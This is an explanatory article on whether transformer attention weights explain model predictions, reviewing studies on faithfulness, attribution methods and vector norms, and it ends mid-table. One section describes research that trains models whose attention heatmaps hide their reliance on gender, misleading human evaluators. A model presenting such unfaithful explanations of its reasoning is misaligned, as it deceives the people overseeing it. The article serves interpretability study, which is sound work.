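# What attention weights can and cannot show about how a transformer uses context

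## What is an attention weight, and what would it be evidence of?

An attention weight is a number between 0 and 1 that a transformer, the standard type of neural network for large language models, computes while processing a text. Each weight links two positions in the text and sets how much one contributes to an average that the model computes at the other. Anyone with access to a model's internals can extract the weights and draw them as lines between words, and these pictures appear to show which words the model used. Researchers have used the weights to explain individual predictions, recover the grammar of sentences and estimate how much context a model needs. Since 2019, other researchers have challenged these uses, arguing that large weights often don't coincide with large effects on the output.

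### Tokens, layers, heads and the residual stream

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer as a system for machine translation. Attention already existed as an addition to recurrent networks, which process a text one step at a time and carry a summary forward. The transformer dropped the recurrence, so attention is the only way information passes from one position to another.

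Each position holds a token, which is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. BERT, a 2018 Google model used in much of the early research on attention weights, has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and splits rarer words into several. Attention weights are between tokens, so researchers have to calculate the weight between two words if either is split. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) did this in *What Does BERT Look At?*, where about 8% of the words in their data were split. They summed the weights going to the pieces of a word and averaged the weights coming from them, so that the weights from each word still add up to 1.

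The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (768 of them in the smaller version of BERT), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The original transformer had six layers in each of its two halves, the two versions of BERT have 12 and 24, and GPT-3 has 96. In each layer, the attention part mixes information across positions, and then a small feedforward network transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their results to the existing vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. At any depth, leaving aside some rescaling steps, it is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers so far have added.

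Each layer has several attention heads that run in parallel, each with its own parameters and attention weights. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads per layer because a single head would have to blend everything into one average. The smaller BERT has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, or 144 in all. The usual description of a layer joins the heads' outputs end to end and multiplies the result by a matrix, but Elhage and colleagues point out that this is algebraically the same as each head adding its own contribution to the residual stream. This equivalence makes it sensible to speak of one head's contribution and to remove it.

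For a passage of 128 tokens, each of BERT's 144 heads produces 128 × 128 weights, or about 2.4 million in total. Any single picture of "the model's attention" is a selection from these weights or an average over them.

Models differ in which positions a token can draw on. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT by picking 15% of the tokens at random, hiding most of them, and having the model predict the originals from the text on both sides. Every position in BERT can attend to every other. GPT and the left-to-right language models that followed it predict the next token, so each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions.

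Whether a model can attend to later words affects what its attention weights can reflect. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) compares "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired" with the same sentence ending in "wide". "It" refers to the chicken in the first sentence and the road in the second. A left-to-right model has not yet received the last word when it processes "it", so its attention weights at that position are identical in both sentences, however it later interprets the pronoun. In BERT, these weights can differ because the model also attends to later words.

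### How a head computes its weights

At each position a head derives three vectors from the residual stream, by multiplying it with three matrices that the model learned in training. The query represents the position as the one now gathering information. The key represents it as a candidate for other positions to draw on, and the value is the content that it supplies if they do. To find the weight from position *i* to position *j*, the head takes the dot product of the query at *i* and the key at *j* (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results), divides by a constant, and converts the scores for all available positions into proportions:

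$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{l}\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt{d_k}\right)},\qquad o_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,v_j$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors, $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight, and $o_i$ is the average of the value vectors in those proportions. The conversion from scores to proportions is the softmax function. Written for all positions at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices, this is the scaled dot-product attention of Vaswani and colleagues:

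$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Suppose a head processes the three tokens "dogs chase cats" and is now at "cats". Its query and key vectors have 64 entries, as in the original transformer, so the divisor is 8.

| Token | Query · key | Score after dividing by 8 | Exponential of score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | 16 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
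| chase | 8 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| cats | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

The exponentials add up to 11.11, and each weight is one exponential divided by that total. In this example, the value vectors have two entries: (1, 0) for "dogs", (0, 1) for "chase" and (1, 1) for "cats". The weighted average is 0.67 of the "dogs" vector plus 0.24 of the "chase" vector plus 0.09 of the "cats" vector, or about (0.76, 0.33). Another matrix turns this into a vector of the same length as the residual stream, and the head adds it to the residual stream at "cats".

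Without the division by 8, the scores would be 16, 8 and 0, and "dogs" would take more than 99.9% of the weight. Vaswani and colleagues reasoned that if the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, so vectors with more entries give more extreme scores. They suspected that such scores would make the softmax's gradients, which training uses to adjust the model, almost vanish. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives the same formula and the same reason for the scaling, and both are still standard. To stop a left-to-right model from drawing on later tokens, programmers set those tokens' scores to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into weights of exactly zero.

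Only the differences between scores count. Scores of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same three weights as 2, 1 and 0, so a weight of 0.67 does not mean that "dogs" matched the query well in any absolute sense, only that it matched better than the other two. And since the weights must sum to 1, a head has to put its attention somewhere even when nothing in the text fits. (Often it goes to an attention sink, a position that draws much attention while contributing little content.)

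The weights also don't show what information the head transfers. Queries and keys determine where the information comes from, and values determine what it is. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are completely separable. If "dogs" and "chase" had the same value vector in this head, swapping their weights would change the attention pattern but not the head's output.

### From a mixing proportion to a claim about the model

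An attention weight is, by definition, a mixing proportion in one head, at one layer, for one position. Clark and colleagues call attention "naturally interpretable" because the weight has a clear meaning as the share that a word gets when the model computes the next representation of the current word.

People generally want to know which words mattered to the model's answer. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (Brauwers and Frasincar, 2022) describes each weight as a direct indication of how important a vector is relative to the others for the problem at hand, and adds that this can help in understanding how inputs relate to outputs. The second claim is much bigger than the first, because it implies that a large weight on a word is a sign that the word mattered to the answer.

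Attention weights can also be read as evidence that a model represents grammar. Vaswani and colleagues noted, based on some examples in an appendix, that many heads seemed to behave in ways related to the syntactic structure of the sentence. If a head regularly puts a large weight on a verb when processing its object, one may conclude that the model represents the link between the two, and perhaps that the weights encode the syntax of the whole sentence. The weights can also be read as evidence of how much context the model needs. If most of the weight falls on nearby tokens, one may conclude that the model needs only those tokens and that the rest of a long text could be removed.

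All of these go beyond what an attention weight measures. In the smaller BERT, a head in the third layer contributes to a sum that passes through nine more layers before the model predicts anything. Other heads add to that sum, and so do the feedforward networks, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters and have no attention weights. The architecture also allows later components to cancel what earlier ones added. Elhage and colleagues report tentative evidence that some heads and feedforward neurons clear information out of the residual stream by writing its negative back in. If a later layer cancelled a head's contribution in this way, a high attention weight between two words would stay just as high.

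### Plausible and faithful explanations

Interpretability researchers call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its prediction. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg argued that much of the literature blurred this distinction, and that this was dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of the prediction. If the explanation is convincing but misrepresents how the program reached its prediction, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation. In a later paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they explained that an interpretation can persuade people whether or not it is faithful, and whether or not the model's prediction was right.

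Readers are especially prone to this confusion with attention pictures because the pictures consist of words they already understand. In a schematic example that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, the pronoun "it" in the chicken sentence gives high weights to "chicken" and "road". They call this sensible, since the pronoun could refer to either. It is, but that judgement rests on an English speaker's knowledge of the sentence, and it would be the same if later layers of the model entirely ignored the head that produced these weights.

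Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people should not be asked to judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who could tell would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also argue against testing faithfulness by measuring whether people work better with the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the model when content words were highlighted and would make better decisions, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with the model's computation.

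They rule out human-provided labels for the same reason, which limits the grammatical reading of attention weights. A close match between the weights and a linguist's analysis of a sentence is evidence that the weights carry grammatical information. But that analysis is a human standard, and the model might produce the match without relying on it.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that one counterexample doesn't make an explanation method worthless, because any explanation simplifies the model and will fail on some inputs. They propose asking how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. That seems the right question for attention weights, since the weights of a small sentiment classifier might be a fair guide to its predictions even if those of a large language model are not.

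### Observing the weights and intervening on the model

Observing attention means running the model unchanged, recording the weights and comparing them with something else, such as a reader's intuition or a grammatical annotation. Intervening means changing the input or a part of the model, then running it again to see what happens to the output. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) describe the past several years of research as a move from observation to intervention. They regard pictures of attention as a good source of hypotheses but poor evidence of what causes a model's behaviour.

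A model used a word if its output would have been different, other things equal, had the word been missing or its information blocked. A single run doesn't include that comparison, and neither do many runs if no one alters the model or its inputs. A sentiment classifier might put large weights on "dreadful" in a thousand negative reviews and classify every one correctly, even though the information that determines its predictions travels by another route. The weights and the predictions would be correlated because both depend on the review.

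An intervention has to fit the claim it tests. To test whether certain words mattered, one can erase them and check whether the prediction changes. Jacovi and Goldberg credit two research groups, both writing in 2019, with turning erasure into two measures. Comprehensiveness is how much the output changes when the supposedly important words are removed, and sufficiency is how well the model does with only those words. To test a claim about what a head does, one ablates the head by setting its output to zero, or to its average over a dataset, and measures what the model can no longer do. To test a claim about distance, one blocks attention beyond a certain range.

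These tests also have weaknesses, some of which Kadem and Zheng describe. When two heads do the same job, removing either one changes little, but removing both may change a great deal. Finding little change after removing one head is therefore only weak evidence that the head did nothing. Setting a head's output to zero can also put the model into a state that never arises in normal operation, which may cause some of the damage. Replacing the output with its average reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

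To test whether a head's attention weight on a word affects the prediction, one has to change that weight and keep the text fixed. Erasing the word removes it from every head at once. If the prediction then changes, the word mattered, but any particular head's weight on it may not have.

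## Do attention weights explain a model's prediction?

Many researchers presented attention weights as explanations of a model's predictions, but as far as Jain and Wallace (2019) knew, nobody had formally tested whether they were. Jain and Wallace ran such tests in *Attention is not Explanation* and concluded that the weights largely fail to explain predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, disputed both the design of the tests and the conclusion.

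These first experiments used recurrent classifiers, not transformers. In a typical model in the debate, a recurrent encoder runs over the text in both directions and produces one vector per word. An attention layer gives each vector a weight, and a final layer turns the weighted average into a prediction, such as whether a film review is positive. Each text has only one set of weights, so there is no need to choose among 144 heads, and only one layer comes between the weights and the prediction. In these two respects, the classifiers are easier to interpret than a transformer.

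### Two conditions for an explanation

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights faithfully explain predictions, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance. They also reasoned that different weights should lead to different predictions, since otherwise two heatmaps could highlight entirely different words and explain the same prediction equally well.

They tested whether attention weights agree with two other measures of a word's importance. The gradient measures how fast the prediction changes with small changes to a word's input, and they computed it with the attention weights held fixed. Leave-one-out measures how much deleting the word changes the prediction. For each text, they ranked the words by attention weight and by each of these measures, then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ. This is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same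 order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.4 means the rankings agree on 70% of pairs.

They compared the recurrent encoder with a much simpler one that transforms each word's vector separately, so no information passes between words. They call it the averaging encoder because the attention layer averages these vectors. The table shows the average τ between attention weights and gradients for six of their datasets, giving a range where the two classes differ.

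| Dataset | Recurrent encoder | Averaging encoder |
|---|---|---|
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 |
| IMDB (whole film reviews) | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups (hockey or baseball) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 |
| AG News (world or business) | 0.35–0.42 | 0.75–0.77 |
| Diabetes (hospital discharge summaries) | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 |
| Anaemia (hospital discharge summaries) | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 |

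With the recurrent encoder, agreement was modest for the film reviews and almost absent for the newsgroup posts. Leave-one-out gave similar or slightly lower figures, such as 0.30 to 0.34 on the two film-review datasets.

Jain and Wallace acknowledge that the many irrelevant words in a text may add noise to the rankings and lower τ, but they point out that the same noise should affect every comparison. On nearly all datasets, gradients and leave-one-out agreed considerably better with each other than either did with attention, and the averaging encoder's weights agreed well with both. Jain and Wallace also admit that neither gradients nor leave-one-out is the ground truth, and that how strong the agreement should be is subjective.

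They tested the other condition in two ways. In the permutation test, they shuffled a text's attention weights among its words 100 times, leaving the encoder's vectors unchanged, and recorded the median change in the prediction. In the adversarial search, they looked for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference between two sets of weights with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets and at most about 0.69.

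In both tests, changing the weights often left the prediction almost unchanged. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste", which looks like a sensible reason for the prediction. The search found weights that highlighted "was" instead, and the model's score stayed at 0.01 on a scale where 0 is negative. Shuffling the weights changed this score by a median of 0.006. Across the datasets, the search frequently found weights with close to the maximum divergence from the originals, even for texts where a single word had a very large weight.

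The diabetes dataset was an exception. When the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, shuffling the weights often changed the prediction greatly, and it was hard to find very different weights that preserved it. Jain and Wallace think this is because a few words in the summaries are highly reliable signs of the diagnosis, so the prediction changes sharply when the model gives them too little weight. Summaries for patients without the diagnosis have no such words, and their weights were as easy to replace as those in the other datasets.

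### Why the encoder makes such a difference

In a yes-or-no classifier of this kind, the final layer is linear until its last step, a function σ that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The prediction therefore depends only on a weighted average of one score per word:

$$\hat{y}=\sigma\Big(\theta\cdot\sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)=\sigma\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t s_t\Big),\qquad s_t=\theta\cdot h_t$$

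Here $h_t$ is the encoder's vector for word *t*, $\alpha_t$ is its attention weight, and θ holds the final layer's parameters. Suppose a review reads "what a waste", and the model gives a weight of 0.8 to "waste" and 0.1 to each of the other words. The table shows the effect of swapping the weights of "waste" and "what" in two invented cases.

| Encoder | Scores of "what", "a", "waste" | Prediction with 0.8 on "waste" | Prediction with 0.8 on "what" |
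|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps words separate | 0, 0, −6 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Mixes words together | −4.6, −4.7, −4.9 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

In the second case, all three vectors carry the information that the review is negative, so which of them gets the weight barely affects the prediction. Jain and Wallace suspected that this happened in their recurrent models, where the vector at "was" had absorbed information from the whole review. A heatmap that highlights "was" wrongly presents the weight on that vector as a weight on the word itself.

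Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, found further evidence for this with a different test. They set chosen attention weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. They held attention to a weaker standard than Jain and Wallace did, requiring only that the weights reflect how much the final layer depends on each encoder vector, whatever that vector contains. Their models sorted questions by topic and reviews by rating, into five or ten classes. Some models attended first to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences, while others attended to all the words at once.

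When Serrano and Smith removed a single item, the results were fairly favourable to attention. Removing the item with the highest weight nearly always changed the output more than removing a random item, and the exceptions were mostly near ties. But the difference in effect was often close to zero, even when the weights differed by 0.4. In the vast majority of texts, removing the highest-weighted item did not change the decision, even in models that usually had ten or fewer sentences to attend to. They explain this partly by redundancy. For example, several sentences in a question about sport may each be enough to identify the topic.

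One test allowed for redundancy by removing items cumulatively, from the top of a ranking down, until the decision changed. If a ranking reflects importance, the decision should change after few removals. Ranking by attention weight did better than a random order but often much worse than ranking by gradient. In 10 of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals for more than half of the texts. In all 16, it needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. Some of the models that attended to all words at once kept their decision until a large share of the hundreds of words in a text had been removed, so the few words with large weights were not the reason for the decision in those cases.

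The encoder again made a large difference. Decisions changed much sooner in models whose encoder combined each word only with its two neighbours on either side, and sooner still in models with no encoder. Without an encoder, ranking by attention weights worked about as well as ranking by gradients, or better. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy predictor of importance, which seems fair, since the results ranged from good to poor depending on how much the encoder mixed words together.

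Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, argue that training a recurrent model to classify whole texts does nothing to encourage it to preserve each word's identity in the vector at that word's position. They propose several ways to correct this. One attaches the word's original vector to the encoder's output, another penalises outputs that are far from the original vector, and a third trains the model to predict hidden words as well, as in BERT. They report that their findings support attention as a faithful interpretation of the modified models. However, they define a faithful set of weights as one that falls mostly on words a human reader would consider relevant, which in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms tests whether an explanation is plausible rather than faithful.

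### Are hand-picked weights a fair test?

Wiegreffe and Pinter found Jain and Wallace's rank comparisons convincing, but they had two objections to the experiments with alternative weights.

Wiegreffe and Pinter call their first objection "attention distribution is not a primitive". A model computes its attention weights with parameters that it learned together with the encoder and the final layer, and these parts depend on each other. Jain and Wallace disconnected the weights from those parameters and searched for new weights separately for each text, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce such weights, let alone across a whole dataset. They note that their adversarial weights may be unlikely under the model's own attention parameters.

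The other objection is that "existence does not entail exclusivity". Attention weights may provide *an* explanation without providing the only one, so finding another set of weights that gives the same prediction doesn't refute the original. Such sets are also unsurprising, because an average IMDB review has 179 words and the classifier reduces their scores to a single number, which many different weightings can reproduce.

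This is a good reason not to treat every alternative heatmap as an equally good explanation. It is a weaker objection to the permutation test, at least for a causal claim. Someone might say that the model classified a review as negative because it gave a large weight to "waste". If the output barely changes when that weight goes to other words, the claim is false for that review, even if the model would never have produced the shuffled weights itself.

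Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own, again on recurrent yes-or-no classifiers. One replaces the learned weights with uniform ones and retrains the model, to see whether it needs attention. On the two news datasets, this changed F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, by less than 0.01, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped these datasets, commenting that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On IMDB, uniform weights reduced F1 from 0.902 to 0.879, and on diabetes from 0.775 to 0.706.

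Wiegreffe and Pinter also measured how much the weights vary by chance, by training eight models that differed only in their random starting values. The weights hardly varied on SST but varied a lot on the texts of patients without diabetes. The very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for those texts are therefore less remarkable than they look.

The guided test measures whether learned weights are useful to a different model. Wiegreffe and Pinter built a simple network that processes each word without access to its neighbours, and made it use a fixed set of weights for each text. These weights were uniform, taken from the ordinary recurrent model, or taken from an adversarial one.

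The adversarial weights come from their last test, in which they trained a complete second model to reproduce the first model's predictions while keeping its attention weights far from the first model's. This addresses their own objection, since the new weights come from a single set of trained parameters that works for every text. The table gives F1 scores for the four remaining datasets.

| Dataset | Recurrent model, learned weights | Recurrent model, uniform weights | Word-by-word model, uniform weights | Word-by-word model, weights from recurrent model | Word-by-word model, adversarial weights |
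|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the word-by-word model performed better with weights from the ordinary recurrent model than with uniform weights or weights it learned for itself. It performed much worse with adversarial weights on three of the four. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that ordinary attention weights carry information about which words matter.

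The adversarial weights did as well as the originals only on the Anaemia dataset. Wiegreffe and Pinter point to the dataset's many positive cases and the few telling words in each, which make it hard to replace useful weights with different ones. The adversarial weights also stayed closer to the originals there than on the other datasets.

The guided test shows that ordinary weights tend to fall on words that are informative on their own. It doesn't show that the recurrent model's predictions depended on those weights, and the adversarial models give reason to doubt that they did. On IMDB, the adversary's weights reduced the word-by-word model's score to 0.700, but the adversary itself scored 0.905, slightly above the original model. Most likely, its recurrent encoder had moved the relevant information to the positions it attended to, where a model without context couldn't access it. The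 diabetes result is harder to interpret because that adversary scored only 0.690, so its weights may have performed poorly partly because it was a worse model.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also plotted how much the predictions changed as they forced the weights further apart. On most datasets, the weights could change a lot with little effect on the predictions, which they say supports the claim that attention is easy to manipulate. But the predictions changed clearly more than in Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search, which Wiegreffe and Pinter think considerably exaggerates how easy manipulation is. On the diabetes dataset, the weights were hard to change without affecting the predictions, as Jain and Wallace had also found.

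Tutek and Šnajder repeated this experiment and found it hard to interpret. An adversary trained to copy another model's predictions also has to copy its mistakes, so it probably learns the same patterns in the data and similar weights. They also point out that a large divergence doesn't show whether the new weights are misleading or fall on other words that are just as relevant.

### Models with deliberately misleading attention

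Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, 2019) trained models whose attention weights were misleading about what the models relied on. They criticized Jain and Wallace on the grounds that no one would rely on weights that a model doesn't produce. So they chose tasks where certain words were known to be necessary for high accuracy, and added a penalty to the training objective for attending to those words.

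In one task, the model had to tell from a short biography whether someone was a surgeon or another kind of physician. Most of the surgeons in the data were men, and Pruthi and colleagues increased this imbalance to encourage models to use gender. When words such as "she" and "Mr" were anonymised, a recurrent model's accuracy fell from 96.4% to 93.3%. After training with the penalty, the model gave these words almost no attention but still scored at least 96.4%, so it must have been using them.

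They obtained similar results with BERT, in one of the few early experiments in the debate to include a transformer. They blocked attention between the penalised words and the rest of the text in every layer, so that information could not pass between the two groups. Only the special position from which BERT makes its prediction could draw on both. In a sentiment task, they attached an irrelevant sentence from Wikipedia to each film review, so a model that ignored the review could do no better than chance. BERT stayed above 90% accuracy while the highest share of attention that any head gave to the review fell from 96.2% to about 0.001%.

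The models still used the words covered by the penalty, but in different ways. In a task about identifying gender from pronouns, Pruthi and colleagues set the attention weights on the pronouns to exactly zero after training. The recurrent model still classified over 99% of texts correctly, because its encoder had already passed the pronouns' information to neighbouring positions. Accuracy fell to about 50% for a model with no encoder, which had learned larger vectors for the pronouns during training to offset their tiny weights.

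These results show that a small weight on a word does not prove the model ignored it, which matters if the person presenting the heatmap also trained the model. Pruthi and colleagues worry about a company that uses attention weights to reassure a regulator that its hiring software disregards gender. The results do not show that attention misleads in models trained normally.

They also tested whether manipulated attention would fool people. Three graduate students looked at predictions from recurrent models, 50 for each type of model, with the attention weights highlighted, and said whether gender had influenced each one. They answered yes for 66% of the predictions with ordinary attention and 0% with manipulated attention, although both models relied on gender. The students also rated how well the highlighted words captured the reasons for the predictions, on a scale from 1 to 4. They gave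 the ordinary model 3.00 and the manipulated one 2.67. An adversary trained by Wiegreffe and Pinter's method scored only 1.00, since it tended to put all its attention on one uninformative word.

Three people are too few to estimate how often such heatmaps would mislead the wider public, even though the three agreed almost perfectly. But the study is a clear example of a plausible explanation that isn't faithful, since the readers trusted the misleading model nearly as much as the ordinary one.

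### What the two sides disagree about

The papers by Jain and Wallace and by Wiegreffe and Pinter agree on most of the facts, despite their titles. Both accept that in recurrent classifiers the weights often match other importance measures poorly, and that very different weights can give nearly the same predictions. Their factual disagreement is mainly about degree. Jain and Wallace's search makes the weights look almost freely replaceable, while Wiegreffe and Pinter's trained adversaries suggest that this varies between datasets and that ordinary training finds weights with some connection to the task.

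Much of the remaining disagreement is about what "explanation" means. Jain and Wallace want to know how far each word was responsible for the output, so they require explanations to be faithful. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that other researchers call any plausible account of a decision an explanation. Such an account can be like the stories people tell to justify past actions, which may not match what happened in their brains. Under that definition, one prediction can have several explanations, and evaluating them requires human judges, whom Jain and Wallace didn't consult. Wiegreffe and Pinter also mention a weaker sense of transparency, in which attention weights count as transparent because they are an understandable part of the model's computation.

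They make a substantial concession, however, on the question of which words a prediction depended on. They accept that Jain and Wallace's definition makes their requirement reasonable. If a model can produce the same prediction with several very different sets of weights, then analysing attention doesn't reveal how the inputs led to the output. They advise caution to anyone who wants "one true, faithful interpretation" from attention.

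Grimsley and colleagues (2020) went further and argued that attention cannot be a causal explanation by definition, because one can't change the attention weights while keeping the rest of the network constant. This seems too strong for a one-layer classifier, where Jain and Wallace changed the weights without changing the encoder's vectors. The objection is more serious for a deep transformer, where changing the weights in one layer alters the inputs to every later layer.

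The answer may also depend on the task. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) cites work by Vashishth and colleagues (2019) in which random attention weights barely affected text classification, while uniform weights made a translation model much worse. Most of the debate was about text classification, for which these results suggest attention isn't very important.

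### Measuring importance directly

Bastings and Filippova propose that researchers avoid the argument over definitions by stating what an explanation is for and who will use it. In most of the papers they reviewed, the implicit goal was to find the input words that mattered most to a prediction, and the implicit user was a developer who needed a faithful answer. They argue that researchers with this goal have no good reason to use attention, because other methods exist for that purpose.

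These methods are known as input attribution or saliency methods, and they give each input word a score for its effect on the output. Bastings and Filippova describe three families:

- Gradient methods calculate how the output responds to small changes in a word's vector. A common version, gradient × input, multiplies this gradient by the vector itself, giving $x_i\cdot\nabla_{x_i}f(x)$. The gradient alone shows how sensitive the model is to changes at that position, while the product estimates how much the actual word contributed.
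- Propagation methods start from the output and divide it among the inputs of each layer in turn, working backwards until they reach the words.
- Occlusion methods erase each word in turn, as leave-one-out does, so a text of *n* words requires *n* + 1 runs of the model.

All of these methods account for the whole computation from the input words to the prediction, whereas an attention weight describes a single step. Attention weights are easy to extract, but Bastings and Filippova note that computing a gradient takes only one line of code and one extra backward pass through the model. They also find it odd that researchers judge attention by comparing it with gradients when they could use the gradients instead. Even in translation, where researchers first used attention to show which words correspond, attribution methods have produced better word alignments.

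Bastings and Filippova don't claim that attribution is a complete answer. Erasing a word creates a text unlike anything in the training data, and the model may react to the strangeness rather than to the missing word. Some attribution methods have given unreliable results. A list of scores, one per word, also can't fully explain a prediction that depends on how words combine. Bastings and Filippova still think the role of attention inside a model is worth studying, and they accept that heatmaps may be useful to other users. In one study they cite, people finished a task faster with attention trained on human annotations than with ordinary attention.

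Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, worked out mathematically how these scores relate to attention weights. They studied a small transformer-style classifier with one attention layer, in which a special position gathers information from the text and a linear layer turns the result into a prediction. For a single head, the gradient of the output with respect to the vector $e_t$ of token *t* is:

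$$\nabla_{e_t}f=\alpha_t\left[W_v^{T}w+\frac{w\cdot\left(v_t-\sum_s\alpha_s v_s\right)}{\sqrt{d_k}}\,W_k^{T}q\right]$$

The vector *w* holds the weights of the final layer, *q* is the query at the special position, $v_t$ is the token's value vector, and $W_v$ and $W_k$ are the matrices that produce values and keys. The first term in the brackets captures the effect of changing what the token contributes, and the second captures the effect of changing how much attention it gets.

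The attention weight $\alpha_t$ multiplies the whole expression, which helps explain why attention and gradients often correlate in simple models. But the expression also includes the values and the final layer, which can make a token count for little or count against the predicted class. Attention weights leave out the values and the final layer, and they can't show that a token counts against the class because they are never negative. If the products $w\cdot v_t$ for two tokens are 0.1 and −2, and their attention weights are 0.6 and 0.2, their contributions to the output are 0.06 and −0.4. The second token gets a third as much attention as the first but has almost seven times the effect, in the opposite direction.

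Lopardo and colleagues derived a similar result for LIME, which repeatedly removes random sets of words from a text and fits a linear model to the resulting predictions. For long texts, LIME's score for a token depends mainly on $\alpha_t\,(w\cdot v_t)$, minus the same quantity for the placeholder that replaces removed words. If the final layer cancels a token's value, so that $w\cdot v_t=0$, the token's attention weight does not affect its LIME score. Lopardo and colleagues agree with Bastings and Filippova that attribution methods reveal more than attention weights.

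Their examples also show that attribution methods differ from one another. For one review, all the methods they tried identified "questionable" as highly significant, but only LIME and gradient × input showed that it counted against a positive verdict. Unlike every other method, attention weights ranked "popular" first, whether they were averaged over heads or taken from the highest head. Lopardo and colleagues also cite experiments by Neely and colleagues (2021 and 2022), who found that explanation methods often don't correlate with one another and argued that agreement between them is a poor test of quality. That argument weakens the first of Jain and Wallace's conditions. A low correlation with gradients shows that attention and gradients differ, but finding out which is the better guide takes something like Serrano and Smith's removal test.

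The formulas hold, exactly or approximately, for a one-layer model with no residual stream or feedforward network. To check a deeper model, Lopardo and colleagues trained a classifier with six layers of six heads and compared LIME's scores with the average attention in the first layer. For the one review they report, the correlation was −0.42, or 0.67 when they ignored the signs of LIME's scores. They attribute the minus sign to the review being negative. This suggests some relationship between attention and importance in a deeper model, but one review is too little evidence to tell how strong or common it is.

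Wen and colleagues (2024), cited by Lopardo and colleagues, give another reason for caution. They studied transformers trained on sequences of nested brackets and showed that one layer's attention pattern could be nearly random while the model remained highly accurate.

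## Why can a word receive much attention and contribute little?

An attention head multiplies each token's vector by its weight and adds up the results, so a token with a large weight adds little to the head's output if its vector is short. Suppose the vectors in the "dogs chase cats" example had lengths of 0.1, 2 and 1 instead of those given earlier.

| Token | Attention weight | Length of vector | Size of contribution |
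|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| chase | 0.24 | 2 | 0.49 |
| cats | 0.09 | 1 | 0.09 |

(The 0.49 comes from the unrounded weight, 0.245.) "Dogs" has two thirds of the weight but makes the smallest contribution. "Chase" has little more than a third as much weight as "dogs" but contributes about seven times as much. In a picture of the weights, the thickest line would go to the token that adds least to this head's output.

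### Measuring the length of a contribution

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring these contributions directly. They start by rewriting a head's output as a sum with one term per token:

$$y_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j),\qquad f(x)=\left(xW^V+b^V\right)W^O$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector that enters the layer at position *j*. The matrix $W^V$ and the constant $b^V$ turn it into a value vector, and $W^O$ maps that to $f(x_j)$, which has the same dimension as the residual stream. The contribution of token *j* is $\alpha_{ij}f(x_j)$, and its size is the vector's length, $\|\alpha_{ij}f(x_j)\|$. For a whole layer, the size of a token's contribution is the length of the sum of its vectors from all the heads. The vectors have to be added before measuring the length because those from different heads may partly cancel.

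Kobayashi and colleagues ran the smaller BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. Within a head, the length of $f(x)$ typically varied between 0.78 and 1.22 times its average, so for many tokens the weight alone is a reasonable approximation. The approximation fails for certain kinds of token because their vectors are short when their weights are large. The table shows the rank correlation between a token's weight and the length of its vector, which would be −1 if longer vectors always had smaller weights.

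| Kind of token | Correlation of weight and vector length |
|---|---|
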